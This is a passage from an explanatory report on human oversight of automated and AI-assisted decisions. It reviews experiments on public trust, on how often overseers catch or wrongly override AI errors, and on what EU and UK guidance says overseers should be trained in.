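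Such a ranking depends on the range of options the researchers offered. Accuracy would have mattered less if the worst algorithm had been right 95% of the time instead of 80%. But the human share of the decision ranged from nothing to three quarters, so a narrow range does not explain its small effect.

### Higher stakes, larger gains

A human overseer made a larger difference in an American vignette experiment. In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Waldman and Martin (2022) studied legitimacy, roughly whether people accept a decision as valid and feel they should comply with it. They recruited respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and did not aim for a representative sample. One group of 294 people rated decisions made by a computer program, and another group of 305 rated the same decisions made by humans.

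Each respondent read 30 vignettes and moved a slider to show how far they agreed that "This decision is legitimate". The slider ran from −100 to +100, though respondents did not see the numbers. The vignettes varied the type of decision, the data behind it and the share of decisions that turned out to be wrong. In those about the computer program, the organisation also either hired a professional to oversee the decision, notified citizens that a program made it, or did neither.

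Decisions by the program scored −26 on average when the organisation neither notified citizens nor provided oversight, −4 with a notice and +9 with an overseer. Decisions by humans alone scored −9. Some of the gap between −26 and +9 probably reflects the wording, because respondents in the worst case read explicitly that there was no notice or oversight, which few real organisations would announce. Comparing an overseer with a notice is fairer to the program, and the overseer's advantage then shrinks to about 11 points after accounting for the other details.

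Waldman and Martin found that an overseer tended to help more as decisions became more important, the opposite of what they had expected. The table shows how important 400 other people had rated each decision beforehand, and the gain in legitimacy from an overseer compared with a notice.

| Decision | Importance | Gain from an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Which potholes to repair | −8 | 2 (not significant) |
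| How to divide school funds | 42 | 9 |
| Where police should patrol | 42 | 17 |
| Who leaves prison on parole | 66 | 19 |
| Which health services a patient receives | 67 | 13 |

Respondents found the program less legitimate for important decisions than for potholes when it came with only a notice, but the type of decision hardly mattered when there was an overseer. The overseer's effect was only loosely related to importance, since it increased legitimacy more for police patrols than for health services. Still, the results support the idea that people mainly want a human involved when a mistake could seriously harm someone. Legislators have also concentrated oversight duties on these decisions.

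All these decisions were in the public sector. In a companion study of companies, *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2022) found that notices and impact statements did not generally make algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate. A private bank may therefore gain little from using a notice to reassure applicants.

Newer work suggests the subject of the decision matters as well as the stakes. *Trust in artificial intelligence* (Orbán and Stefkovics, 2025) reports a survey experiment with 2,100 people in Hungary. Respondents trusted decisions with human involvement more than automated ones in medical diagnosis, hiring and transport, but not in financial investment. People may expect computers to be good with numbers. Low stakes are not an obvious explanation, because people can lose their savings on an investment. Respondents who understood AI well minded automation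 less, unlike in the British study.

Lünich and colleagues asked 1,205 Germans about decisions on where to build wind turbines. Politicians made the decisions in both versions, either alone or with AI support. Respondents thought the purely human process was slightly better at taking citizens' views into account. The researchers detected no difference in how respondents judged the procedure or its results, and describing the energy transition as a matter of national security did not change this.

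The results of these studies vary partly because the studies make different comparisons. A government that wants to introduce AI needs to know whether people will accept AI with a human involved as readily as a human alone. In Germany, people accepted it almost as readily. An oversight duty applies when AI is already in use, so its effect on public trust is the difference in trust between AI with a human involved and AI alone.

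### What people think a human adds

Involving a human might make a decision seem fairer because people expect the human to catch mistakes, or because they dislike having a machine judge them at all. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) tried to separate these reasons in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*. They recruited 1,598 Americans, also on Mechanical Turk, and described three uses of prediction by public authorities: sending police to areas at risk of violent crime, admitting pupils to a school, and assigning refugees to places where they are likely to find work.

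Each participant read about one of four procedures, applied to all three situations. They rated its fairness and expected accuracy from 1 to 7.

| Procedure | What the human does | Fairness | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | Analyses the case and decides | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| High involvement | Always analyses the case as well as the algorithm, then decides | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Low involvement | Usually relies on the algorithm, and only sometimes analyses the case | 4.84 | 5.01 |
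| Machine only | Nothing, and cannot override the algorithm | 4.64 | 4.83 |

Participants rated the combination of an algorithm and a thorough human highest, followed by the human alone. The differences were modest, and even the algorithm alone scored above the midpoint of the scale. Much of the combination's advantage over the human alone disappeared when the researchers took expected accuracy into account, so participants seem to have preferred it largely because they thought it would make fewer mistakes.

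Participants rated the machine less fair than the human even though they thought it was about as accurate, so expected accuracy did not explain their dislike of it. This fits the strong version of the dignity argument.

However, fixing some of what people find lacking in automated decisions may not require a human. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, presented 4,250 Germans with decisions about a refugee's request to move, a place in a daycare centre and admission to a university course. The decision came from either a human or an automated system. Some participants saw only the outcome, while others also read a bare reference to the applicable regulations, an abstract rule, or reasons that applied the rule to the person concerned.

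When decisions came without good reasons, participants rated the automated ones as less fair than the human ones. Reasons tailored to the individual improved the ratings of both, but they helped the automated decisions more and largely closed the gap. These results fit the weak version of the dignity argument, since people seem to judge automated decisions almost as favorably as human ones when the reasons are good. A bank could therefore reassure applicants more cheaply with explanations than with a human reviewer, though an explanation corrects no errors unless somebody acts on it.

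### Distrusted officials and wrong decisions

People who expect officials to treat them badly have less reason to want one involved. During the Covid-19 pandemic, China's Health Code combined an algorithm's risk assessment with officials' discretion to assign people a colour that determined whether they could move around freely. *China* (2026), a country report on automated decisions by public authorities, describes how the local government in Henan province misused the system in 2022 by giving red codes to people who planned to protest about a banking fraud, which kept them from the demonstrations. After a public outcry, the authorities demoted only a few low-ranking officials.

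*Power in the Loop* (2026) examines how people judge mistaken quarantine decisions. Respondents imagined being ordered to quarantine when they were confident they posed no risk. They were told that the final decision came either from a big-data model alone or from a process that also involved officials. Respondents were less likely to call the decision reasonable if officials had taken part, even after the researchers controlled for trust in local and central government.

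Ethnic minorities, women and people registered as rural residents were especially likely to see full automation as more legitimate. The researchers suggest that these groups expected officials to discriminate against them. Communist Party members were more likely to favour human involvement, and they are better placed to benefit from an official's discretion.

Weaker signs of the same pattern appear in democracies. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found that participants rated purely human decisions as less fair in policing than in the other two situations. They also cite an experiment in which Black Americans preferred red-light cameras to a traffic officer after seeing a picture that suggested the local police employed few Black officers. In the British study, respondents did not clearly want more human involvement in decisions about need-based parking permits, where a council officer has the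 most room for favouritism. *Humans vs. AI*, a survey of 6,643 people in ten European countries by Araujo, Brosius and colleagues, confirmed that trust and political attitudes shape views of automated decisions more generally.

Unlike most other respondents, the Chinese respondents also knew the decision was wrong. Knowing this could affect people's judgments in any country. In Waldman and Martin's experiment, each additional 10 percentage points of wrong decisions lowered the legitimacy of the computer program by 11 points and that of human decision-makers by 15. Even Americans seem to forgive a person less readily than a machine. An official who could have corrected an obvious mistake but didn't may look worse than the algorithm that made it.

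The Chinese study cannot separate distrust of officials from anger at mistakes, because it asked only about wrong decisions. Most of the other experiments have the opposite weakness. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants, for example, judged a procedure without knowing how any case turned out. They gave similar answers about whether they would want the procedure for themselves and for the public, but imagining a decision about oneself is different from being refused. A loan applicant who learns that an officer confirmed her refusal might be glad somebody looked at her file, or might blame the officer for a decision she thinks is unfair.

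### Described oversight and real oversight

Respondents in these experiments react to a description of oversight without seeing the overseer's work, so a bank could raise public trust just as much by appointing an overseer who approves everything.

Waldman and Martin's vignettes varied the share of wrong decisions, between 10% and 50%, independently of how the decisions were governed. Some respondents read that half of the decisions were wrong and that a professional oversaw them. Adding the overseer raised legitimacy ratings by 11 points on average, even though the stated share of wrong decisions stayed the same. Cutting that share by 10 percentage points, for example from 30% to 20%, had almost exactly the same effect.

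An agency that cares only about its reputation could therefore choose the cheaper option, which is likely to be hiring one professional rather than correcting a third of the wrong decisions. But the vignettes mentioned the overseer after the errors, so some respondents may have assumed that the organisation hired her to fix them, and credited her with improvements they expected later.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach came closer to varying the quality of oversight, because they told participants how much work the human did. Adding a human who usually just relied on the machine raised perceived fairness by 0.20 points, and having the human analyse every case raised it by another 0.36. Participants evidently valued more thorough oversight, but more than a third of the total gain came from adding a human who they knew mostly did nothing. Real applicants rarely know how much the human does. A bank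 that tells them only that "a member of staff reviews every decision" leaves them to imagine a thorough review.

People may also be poor at telling strong safeguards from weak ones. In the German studies by König and colleagues, respondents valued transparency about as much when only the organisation using the algorithm had some insight into how it worked as when independent experts tested it thoroughly. They also valued consulting stakeholders on the algorithm about as much as requiring their consent. If people treat oversight the same way, public opinion will put little pressure on a bank to replace a nominal reviewer with an effective one.

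Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people respond when they learn that an AI system's decisions are hard to correct. They showed 1,198 people in the UK descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare benefits and bail. Some read about human officials and others about AI that brought practical benefits. Another group read about the same benefits and about how hard it can be to challenge the AI's decisions or hold it accountable, especially when it is wrong. Two more groups read instead that the state might become dependent on AI, or that the AI's workings were opaque.

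Reading only about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 with human officials to 3.71. It also raised people's sense that they were losing control over important decisions, from 4.14 to 4.50 on a seven-point scale. Among those who also read that decisions were hard to challenge, this sense of lost control rose to 5.36, and trust in government fell below its level with human officials. The warnings about dependence and opacity had similar effects. Depending on the warning, 66% to 71% of respondents wanted the state to use less AI.

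So trust based on an attractive description can collapse when people hear about the weaknesses it leaves out. But respondents read these warnings as facts, with no reply from the government, and other alarming information might have had the same effect. Wuttke and colleagues also described a general difficulty in challenging AI rather than a particular overseer's failure. In a real scandal, people might blame the overseer and still trust the arrangement.

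None of these experiments told respondents what share of the system's errors the overseer caught. Researchers could easily tell one group that the loan officer catches 60% of wrong recommendations, another that she catches 8%, and a third only that she reviews every file. If the third group trusted the bank as much as the first, this would suggest people assume oversight works unless told otherwise. Banks with good overseers would then have a reason to publish their detection rates, and banks with poor ones would have a reason to say only that a human is involved.

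## Laboratory experiments: whether overseers correct the AI

In a laboratory experiment, the researchers know the right answers, so they can count how many of an AI system's errors a person catches. In most experiments, people catch some errors, miss many and change some correct outputs to wrong ones. A person with AI advice usually does better than a person alone, but often worse than the AI alone. Oversight has worked best when people were already good at the task without advice.

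### The option to adjust

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, measured how willing people were to use an algorithm and how accurate the resulting decisions were in the same experiment. Their 292 participants, about half of them students at ETH Zurich, predicted how American school students had ranked in a national maths test. They based each prediction on a profile of nine facts, such as the student's favourite subject and family background. Before each set of five profiles, participants chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers selected human estimates that almost matched the model's, and told participants that both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

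One group had to submit the model's estimates unchanged, while the other could adjust them, acting as humans in the loop. Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they could not adjust its estimates and 73% when they could. Those who could adjust were also more confident in their predictions, but their predictions were slightly worse, missing the true rank by an average of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for the other group.

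Participants changed 63% of the estimates, so inattention doesn't explain the loss. The average change was about 7 percentiles. If errors follow a bell curve, random changes of that size would have raised the average error to roughly 19 percentiles, so participants seem to have had some insight but not enough. They would have done better by changing nothing, even though a 63% override rate might reassure a regulator who worries that people review in name only.

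Participants also adjusted the estimates with the largest errors less often than the others (60% versus 64%), and by smaller amounts. This is probably because they saw the same facts as the model. An estimate is badly wrong when a student does much better or worse than the profile suggests, and participants could not tell from the profile which students those were. A loan officer who sees only the system's inputs has the same problem.

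*Overcoming algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) had earlier reported a similar effect on uptake. In three studies, participants could use either their own forecasts or those of an imperfect algorithm. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts. This held even when the researchers severely restricted the changes, so people apparently want some control but don't need much.

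Participants in the earlier studies also performed better when they could modify the algorithm, unlike those in Zurich. The results probably differ because the alternatives to the algorithm did. People who rejected the algorithm in the earlier studies used their own forecasts, which tend to be worse. In Zurich, people who rejected the model received an equally good estimate from a person, so greater uptake could not improve accuracy. Letting staff override a system may therefore improve decisions at a bank where they would otherwise ignore it, but worsen decisions at a bank that would otherwise automate fully.

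The bank might try to get the uptake without the errors by letting its officers make only small changes to the AI's outputs. But Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to disregard or reverse an output, where appropriate and proportionate, so the bank may not be able to do this with high-risk systems.

### Professionals with a fair or a discriminatory AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment on hiring and lending, two uses that the AI Act treats as high-risk. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

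The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. As workers, the applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. As borrowers, they received a sum of money that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back. The researchers then trained AI models to predict these results. A "generic" AI used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" AI did not use gender or nationality.

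Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, either without AI, with the fair AI or with the generic AI. The AI graded each applicant's characteristics and gave an overall grade. The researchers told professionals with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Everyone's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the preference for Germans. With the discriminatory AI, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians, so human review did not prevent the discrimination, despite the warning.

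The professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant 2 points higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, and those with an AI earned no more than those without one. Even a weak influence can produce discrimination if it always favors the same group. If the professionals were otherwise indifferent, they would choose about 550 men and 450 women from 1,000 male-female pairs in which the AI rated the man 2 points higher.

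Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the results as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, because professionals overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences. But those who followed the generic AI may have noticed its discrimination and followed it anyway, since they knew about the risk and were paid for performance, not fairness. The experiment therefore tested overseers' willingness to resist discrimination at least as much as their ability to detect it.

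Interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals help explain this. These professionals saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. Sterz and colleagues' condition of "fitting intentions" is hard to apply here because an employer and a rejected applicant may disagree about which intentions are fitting.

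The professionals also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and more feedback on whether their decisions had been right. A bank could act on both requests, although a sample of thirteen volunteers cannot show how common these attitudes are. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, and monitoring the outcomes of decisions made with AI.

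### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well humans, an AI system and the two together performed a task. To compare different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the results. A *g* of 0.5 means that one group did better by half a standard deviation.

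People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a loan officer does. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so most of the evidence concerns arrangements close to a human in the loop.

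The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where humans alone beat the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI alone beat humans, adding a human made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that earlier researchers had tested with the same interface, pool of participants and level of AI accuracy:

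| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest this is because people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. This supports Green's objection that agencies ask staff to check algorithms that outperform them. A bank that requires its officers to approve every output of a more accurate system should expect to lose some accuracy, unless the officers have information that the system lacks.

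Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated the earlier analysis for generative AI only and found almost the same pattern. The update draws on 420 papers, nearly all of which were not in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is less secure because only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

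In both analyses, results varied greatly between experiments, so readers can infer little about any particular system from an average. The analyses also compare overall performance, which does not show whether people lost accuracy by accepting wrong outputs or rejecting right ones.

### How many errors people catch

BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians examined MRI scans for torn knee ligaments. With AI advice, their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, but automation bias accounted for almost half of their remaining mistakes. In these cases, a clinician had made the right diagnosis alone and the wrong one after seeing a wrong AI diagnosis.

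The oversight worked better than the figure of almost half makes it sound. The AI was right in about 91% of readings, so the clinicians and the AI together outperformed either alone. The clinicians avoided about two-thirds of the AI's errors and replaced fewer than 1% of its correct diagnoses with wrong ones. Across 8,000 readings, correct AI advice led clinicians to fix 833 mistakes, while wrong advice led them to make 132.

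In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors the researchers planted and wrongly disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the planted errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. Unlike the participants in Zurich, these experts were better at catching large errors. They could presumably compare a rating with the lesson itself, whereas the student profiles in Zurich did not contain the test result.

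Lay people did less well in an experiment on AI answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four hard questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants chose between two answers, discussed the question with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, and then answered again. They knew that the model was right most of the time. Its answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

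Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting its answer every time. They gave the right answer to 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, a detection rate of 38%. This overstates how often they caught errors themselves, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. They also rejected about 18% of the model's right answers.

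The table applies the break-even rule from the theory of oversight to these three experiments. The last column gives the AI error rate above which review at these rates would reduce total errors, assuming every rejected output is replaced by its opposite.

| Task | Overseers | Detection rate | False override rate | Break-even AI error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing torn knee ligaments | Clinicians | 67% | 0.7% | 1% |
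| Rating teaching videos | Experts | 44% | 10% | 19% |
| Answering hard questions | Lay people | 38% | 18% | 32% |

The AI was wrong about 9% of the time on the knee scans, far above the break-even rate, so the clinicians' review helped a great deal. It was wrong even more often on the hard questions, 25% of the time, yet the review did harm there. The experiments differ in many ways besides the overseers' skill, but their results vary so widely that we can infer little about safety from knowing that a human reviews every decision.

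People also judge their own oversight poorly. The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians in the knee experiment, and all denied that the AI had misled them. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

Experiments on AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, show the same problem with newer systems. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing agents that wrote code. The overseers ran tests and inspected the results but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. A bank therefore cannot learn how well its loan officer detects errors by asking her or by checking that she opened the file.

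### Why some experiments find automation bias and others algorithm aversion

The same person can show both automation bias, which lowers the detection rate, and algorithm aversion, which raises the false override rate. Recchia and colleagues' participants accepted most of the model's wrong answers and also rejected many right ones. A researcher would report automation bias from the wrong answers alone and might report algorithm aversion from the right answers alone.

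Many experiments on algorithm aversion test whether people want to use an algorithm at all, while experiments on automation bias usually give people an algorithm's advice and measure how far they follow it. Participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment showed no aversion in either respect. They preferred the algorithm to a person, and when they changed an estimate, they changed the algorithm's slightly less than the person's.

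Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer an algorithm's advice to another person's, but that this preference weakens when the alternative is their own judgment. A loan officer who reviews an algorithm's recommendation usually weighs it against her own opinion, so she may be more sceptical than experiments that offer a choice of advisers suggest.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake, and that they avoid the algorithm even when they have seen it outperform the human. In Zurich, participants received no feedback, so they never saw the model fail.

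A run of correct outputs can make overseers less likely to correct later errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong.

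Experience only partly protected radiologists from the AI's errors. Even the most experienced fell from 82% accuracy to 46% when the AI was wrong. In the knee experiment, too, the AI influenced specialists less than other clinicians. Logg and colleagues found that experienced forecasters also relied less on algorithms than lay people did, but this made them less accurate. Experts seem to give advice less weight in general, which helps them when the advice is wrong and hurts them when it is right.

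Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, point out that experiments differ in whether people see the AI's advice before or after forming their own judgment, and whether they know how accurate it is. In one experiment they discuss, participants first predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and then saw a prediction from a program with a stated accuracy of 68%. Few changed their minds, and they had reason not to, since they had already made a judgment and knew the program was only modestly accurate.

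People's existing beliefs also affect which advice they accept. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which participants followed an algorithm more when it rated Black defendants as high-risk or white defendants as low-risk. These participants used the algorithm to support their prejudices, so it is misleading to describe them as biased towards or against algorithms.

There is little evidence on how stakes affect oversight. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment gave up money when they ignored good advice. Recchia and colleagues told some participants that they could earn a £6 bonus for effective questioning, which had no significant effect on accuracy. These sums are tiny compared with a job or a home loan, so the experiments cannot show how people behave when they could lose their own job or seriously harm someone else by making a mistake.

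### What helps people to catch errors

Having overseers judge a case before they see the AI's output is one promising measure. Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 people in Spain, who read witness statements and judged how likely the defendant was to be guilty. The AI's assessment agreed with the statements in two cases and contradicted them in a third. One group judged each case before seeing the assessment, and the other judged it afterwards.

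In the case where the AI was wrong, 66% of those who judged first gave the right answer, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's assessment. But when the first group then saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change it, only 43% ended with the right answer, which was not significantly better than the 34% among people who saw the assessment at the start. Few participants accepted the AI's error outright, but many of those who changed it still gave a wrong answer.

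Judging first also has a drawback when the AI is right. In the two cases with correct advice, 63% of those who saw it first judged both correctly, compared with 35% of those who had not yet seen it. Judging first probably suits systems that often make errors on cases people can judge well. A bank that used it would also need to keep the officer's first judgment, and perhaps send disagreements to a colleague, because the officer may abandon a correct view once she sees the score.

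Recchia and colleagues found a similar effect when some participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. These participants moved less towards the model's preferred answer and did better on the questions it got wrong, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

The evidence for AI explanations is weaker than their popularity with lawmakers might suggest. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour, in which advice from systematically biased AI models lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. When the models also explained their predictions, accuracy still fell by about 9 points. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found no significant benefit from explanations. Their 2026 update linked explanations to larger improvements over humans working alone,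 but that does not show that explanations help people notice when the AI is wrong.

How the output is presented may matter more. BrainFacts describes a hiring study in which users did better with several separate ratings of a candidate than with a single overall score. Reminding them that they were responsible for the final decision did not help. For the loan officer, separate scores for income, debt and payment history might therefore be more useful than a notice that she is accountable. *Check the box!* reports another hiring experiment, in which decision quality depended on how thoroughly people verified the AI's output.

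Presenting an AI agent's work more clearly does not always make overseers more accurate, though. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. A bank might save time with such an interface, but it should not treat its overseers' added confidence as evidence of safety.

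Another approach is to hide advice that is likely to mislead. In the knee experiment, hiding the AI's least reliable diagnoses, on 16 of the 200 scans, would have reduced cases of automation bias by an estimated 42% but total mistakes by only 9%, because clinicians also make mistakes without AI. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* reports simulations in which hiding weak predictions helped when the human was better than the AI, while showing all predictions worked better when the AI was better.

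People who review an AI's doubtful cases may still resolve them poorly. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that researchers had passed to people because the AI had low confidence in its answers. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points where the AI was right, but by only 5 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

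Overseers may also misunderstand their job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops in which people assigned to oversee an AI system that grades tests were inclined to regrade the tests themselves. Some later suggested focusing on cases where the AI was likely to be wrong, such as unusual answers or tests that received no points. Redoing every case gives the overseer an independent judgment but loses most of the time AI saves. None of these measures involves training, which researchers have tested separately in trials with physicians.

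### What short tasks cannot show about a legal duty

The participants in these experiments had few of the powers that the AI Act gives overseers. They could change an answer, but most could not stop the system, ask the provider about a suspicious pattern or request another document from the applicant. The Act also requires deployers to choose competent overseers, so they should not assign a student with no experience of American schools to supervise an admissions system. Oversight that follows the Act could therefore work better than many of these experiments suggest.

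However, participants knew that researchers were studying their decisions, and they worked for only about an hour. A short experiment cannot show whether overseers lose their skills after relying on AI for a long time, or whether they learn a system's weaknesses. It also cannot show whether providers test their products more carefully because they know that a person will examine the outputs. That effect could make systems safer even if overseers rarely caught errors.

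Experiments usually contain many more errors than a good system would make in use, because researchers need frequent errors to measure detection within a short session. The AI was wrong in a third of Agudo and colleagues' cases and in 30% of the later mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. A loan officer whose system is wrong once in every 100 files might approve correct recommendations for days before she sees a mistake, and the radiologists came to trust the AI after it read ten mammograms correctly.

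## What overseers are taught

The AI Act will require overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary competence and training, but it doesn't specify what they should be taught. Going through the overseer's job step by step shows most of what training should cover, and official guidance largely agrees with the result. Information about what real courses teach is much harder to find. Overseers also need some things that no course can provide, such as enough time for each case.

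### The skills the job requires

A caseworker at a welfare agency, for example, might review disability benefit claims with the help of an AI system. The system reads the claim form and medical evidence, recommends an award or a refusal, and gives a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the recommendation is to be right. The caseworker can accept the recommendation, change it or refer the claim to a manager.

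Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into monitoring and intervention. To monitor the system, the caseworker must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she must be able and allowed to act, and a suitable action must be available. These conditions imply at least six skills.

| Skill | What a caseworker without it might get wrong |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject | She doesn't know that multiple sclerosis can come and go, so she accepts a refusal based on one good week |
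| Knowledge of the system's limits and typical failures | She rechecks the claimant's age but not the handwritten doctor's letter, which the system cannot read |
| Reading outputs and confidence scores | She treats a score of 90% as certainty |
| Noticing her own bias | She sees the recommended refusal first, then looks in the file for reasons to support it |
| Deciding when to override | She overturns a refusal only when she is sure that it is wrong |
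| Escalating or stopping the system | She corrects the same error in twelve claims and tells nobody, so it continues in her colleagues' claims |

An experienced caseworker may know disability very well but have no idea where the system is weak, while the engineer who built it may know its weaknesses but little about disability.

Confidence scores are easy to misread even when they are accurate on average. Suppose a system gives every recommendation a score of 90%, and 90% of them are right. If one claim in seven involves a rare condition, the system could be right 95% of the time on common conditions and only 60% of the time on rare ones. A caseworker who knows this will spend more time on the rare conditions, even though their scores are the same.

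Explanations can mislead overseers too. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for patients in written case descriptions. Their accuracy fell significantly when they received a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation.

To decide when to override a decision, an overseer has to judge how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose an agency considers a wrongful refusal four times as bad as a wrongful award, and a caseworker thinks a refusal has a probability *p* of being wrong. Letting it stand has an expected harm of 4*p* and overturning it has an expected harm of 1 − *p*, so she should overturn it if *p* is above 20%. If she overturns only refusals that are more likely wrong than right, she will leave many wrongful ones in place. If the agency never discusses with its staff how bad each mistake is, each caseworker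 has to choose a threshold alone.

The system could apply such a rule by itself if *p* came only from its confidence score. The caseworker helps when she can improve on that estimate, for example because she has read the letter the system could not read.

These skills probably affect her error rates differently. A warning about automation bias may only make her more suspicious of every output, so that she catches more errors but also overrides more correct recommendations. Knowing how the system she oversees fails should help her tell wrong outputs from right ones, and so catch more errors without more false overrides.

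### What official guidance recommends

The minimum training content in the EDPS's 2025 guidance covers most of these skills. Operators should learn how the system works and what it can't do, study examples of wrong recommendations, and practise responding to at least the most common failures. They should know how to reject an output, how to regain control of the decision and what their review is for. If a decision has no objectively right answer, they need criteria for judging it. The EDPS also suggests telling operators which type of error to watch for most closely, which would help the caseworker set her threshold. It treats subject knowledge mainly as something operators should already have.

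In May 2026 the authority followed this with the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which EU institutions can use to assess their own arrangements. Its items on training and skills include:

- mandatory onboarding on the system's capabilities and limits, including how it might fail;
- exercises based on known failures and the lessons learned from them;
- instruction on ethical decision-making;
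- instruction on automation bias and other cognitive biases, to prevent excessive trust;
- periodic tests of how well operators decide without the system;
- rotation between tasks, so that operators don't approve outputs out of habit.

Overseers need to do some work without the system because, as Gaube and colleagues warn, relying on AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it. The EDPS's earlier guidance partly attributes the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 to pilots who relied on automation they did not fully understand and could not fly the plane manually when the automation failed. A periodic test can reveal that a caseworker has lost her skills, but she also needs regular practice to keep them.

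Rotation has a drawback that the checklist doesn't cover. A caseworker who moves to another system every few months may stay more alert, but she has less time to learn how each one fails.

The checklist also includes a review of the oversight procedure whenever the system changes, because an update can make earlier training obsolete. If the agency taught its caseworkers that the system couldn't read handwriting, and a new version reads it but confuses dates, they will check the wrong thing. Senior managers should also receive a refresher on oversight, which seems sensible because they decide how many claims each caseworker handles.

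All this is guidance, and the EDPS did not design the checklist as a formal compliance test. The checklist sets no minimum training hours or pass mark, so an agency could tick "mandatory onboarding" after showing its staff a half-hour video.

The checklist's item on bias also covers only excessive trust in AI. In *Task 5*, the United Kingdom's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) recommends that people who use AI to support decisions learn to manage both "decision-automation bias and automation-distrust bias", the second of which resembles algorithm aversion. The Joint Research Centre's experiment gives this broader advice some support, because recruiters and bankers in it would often have earned more by following the AI. A course that warned them only about excessive trust could have made them follow it even less.

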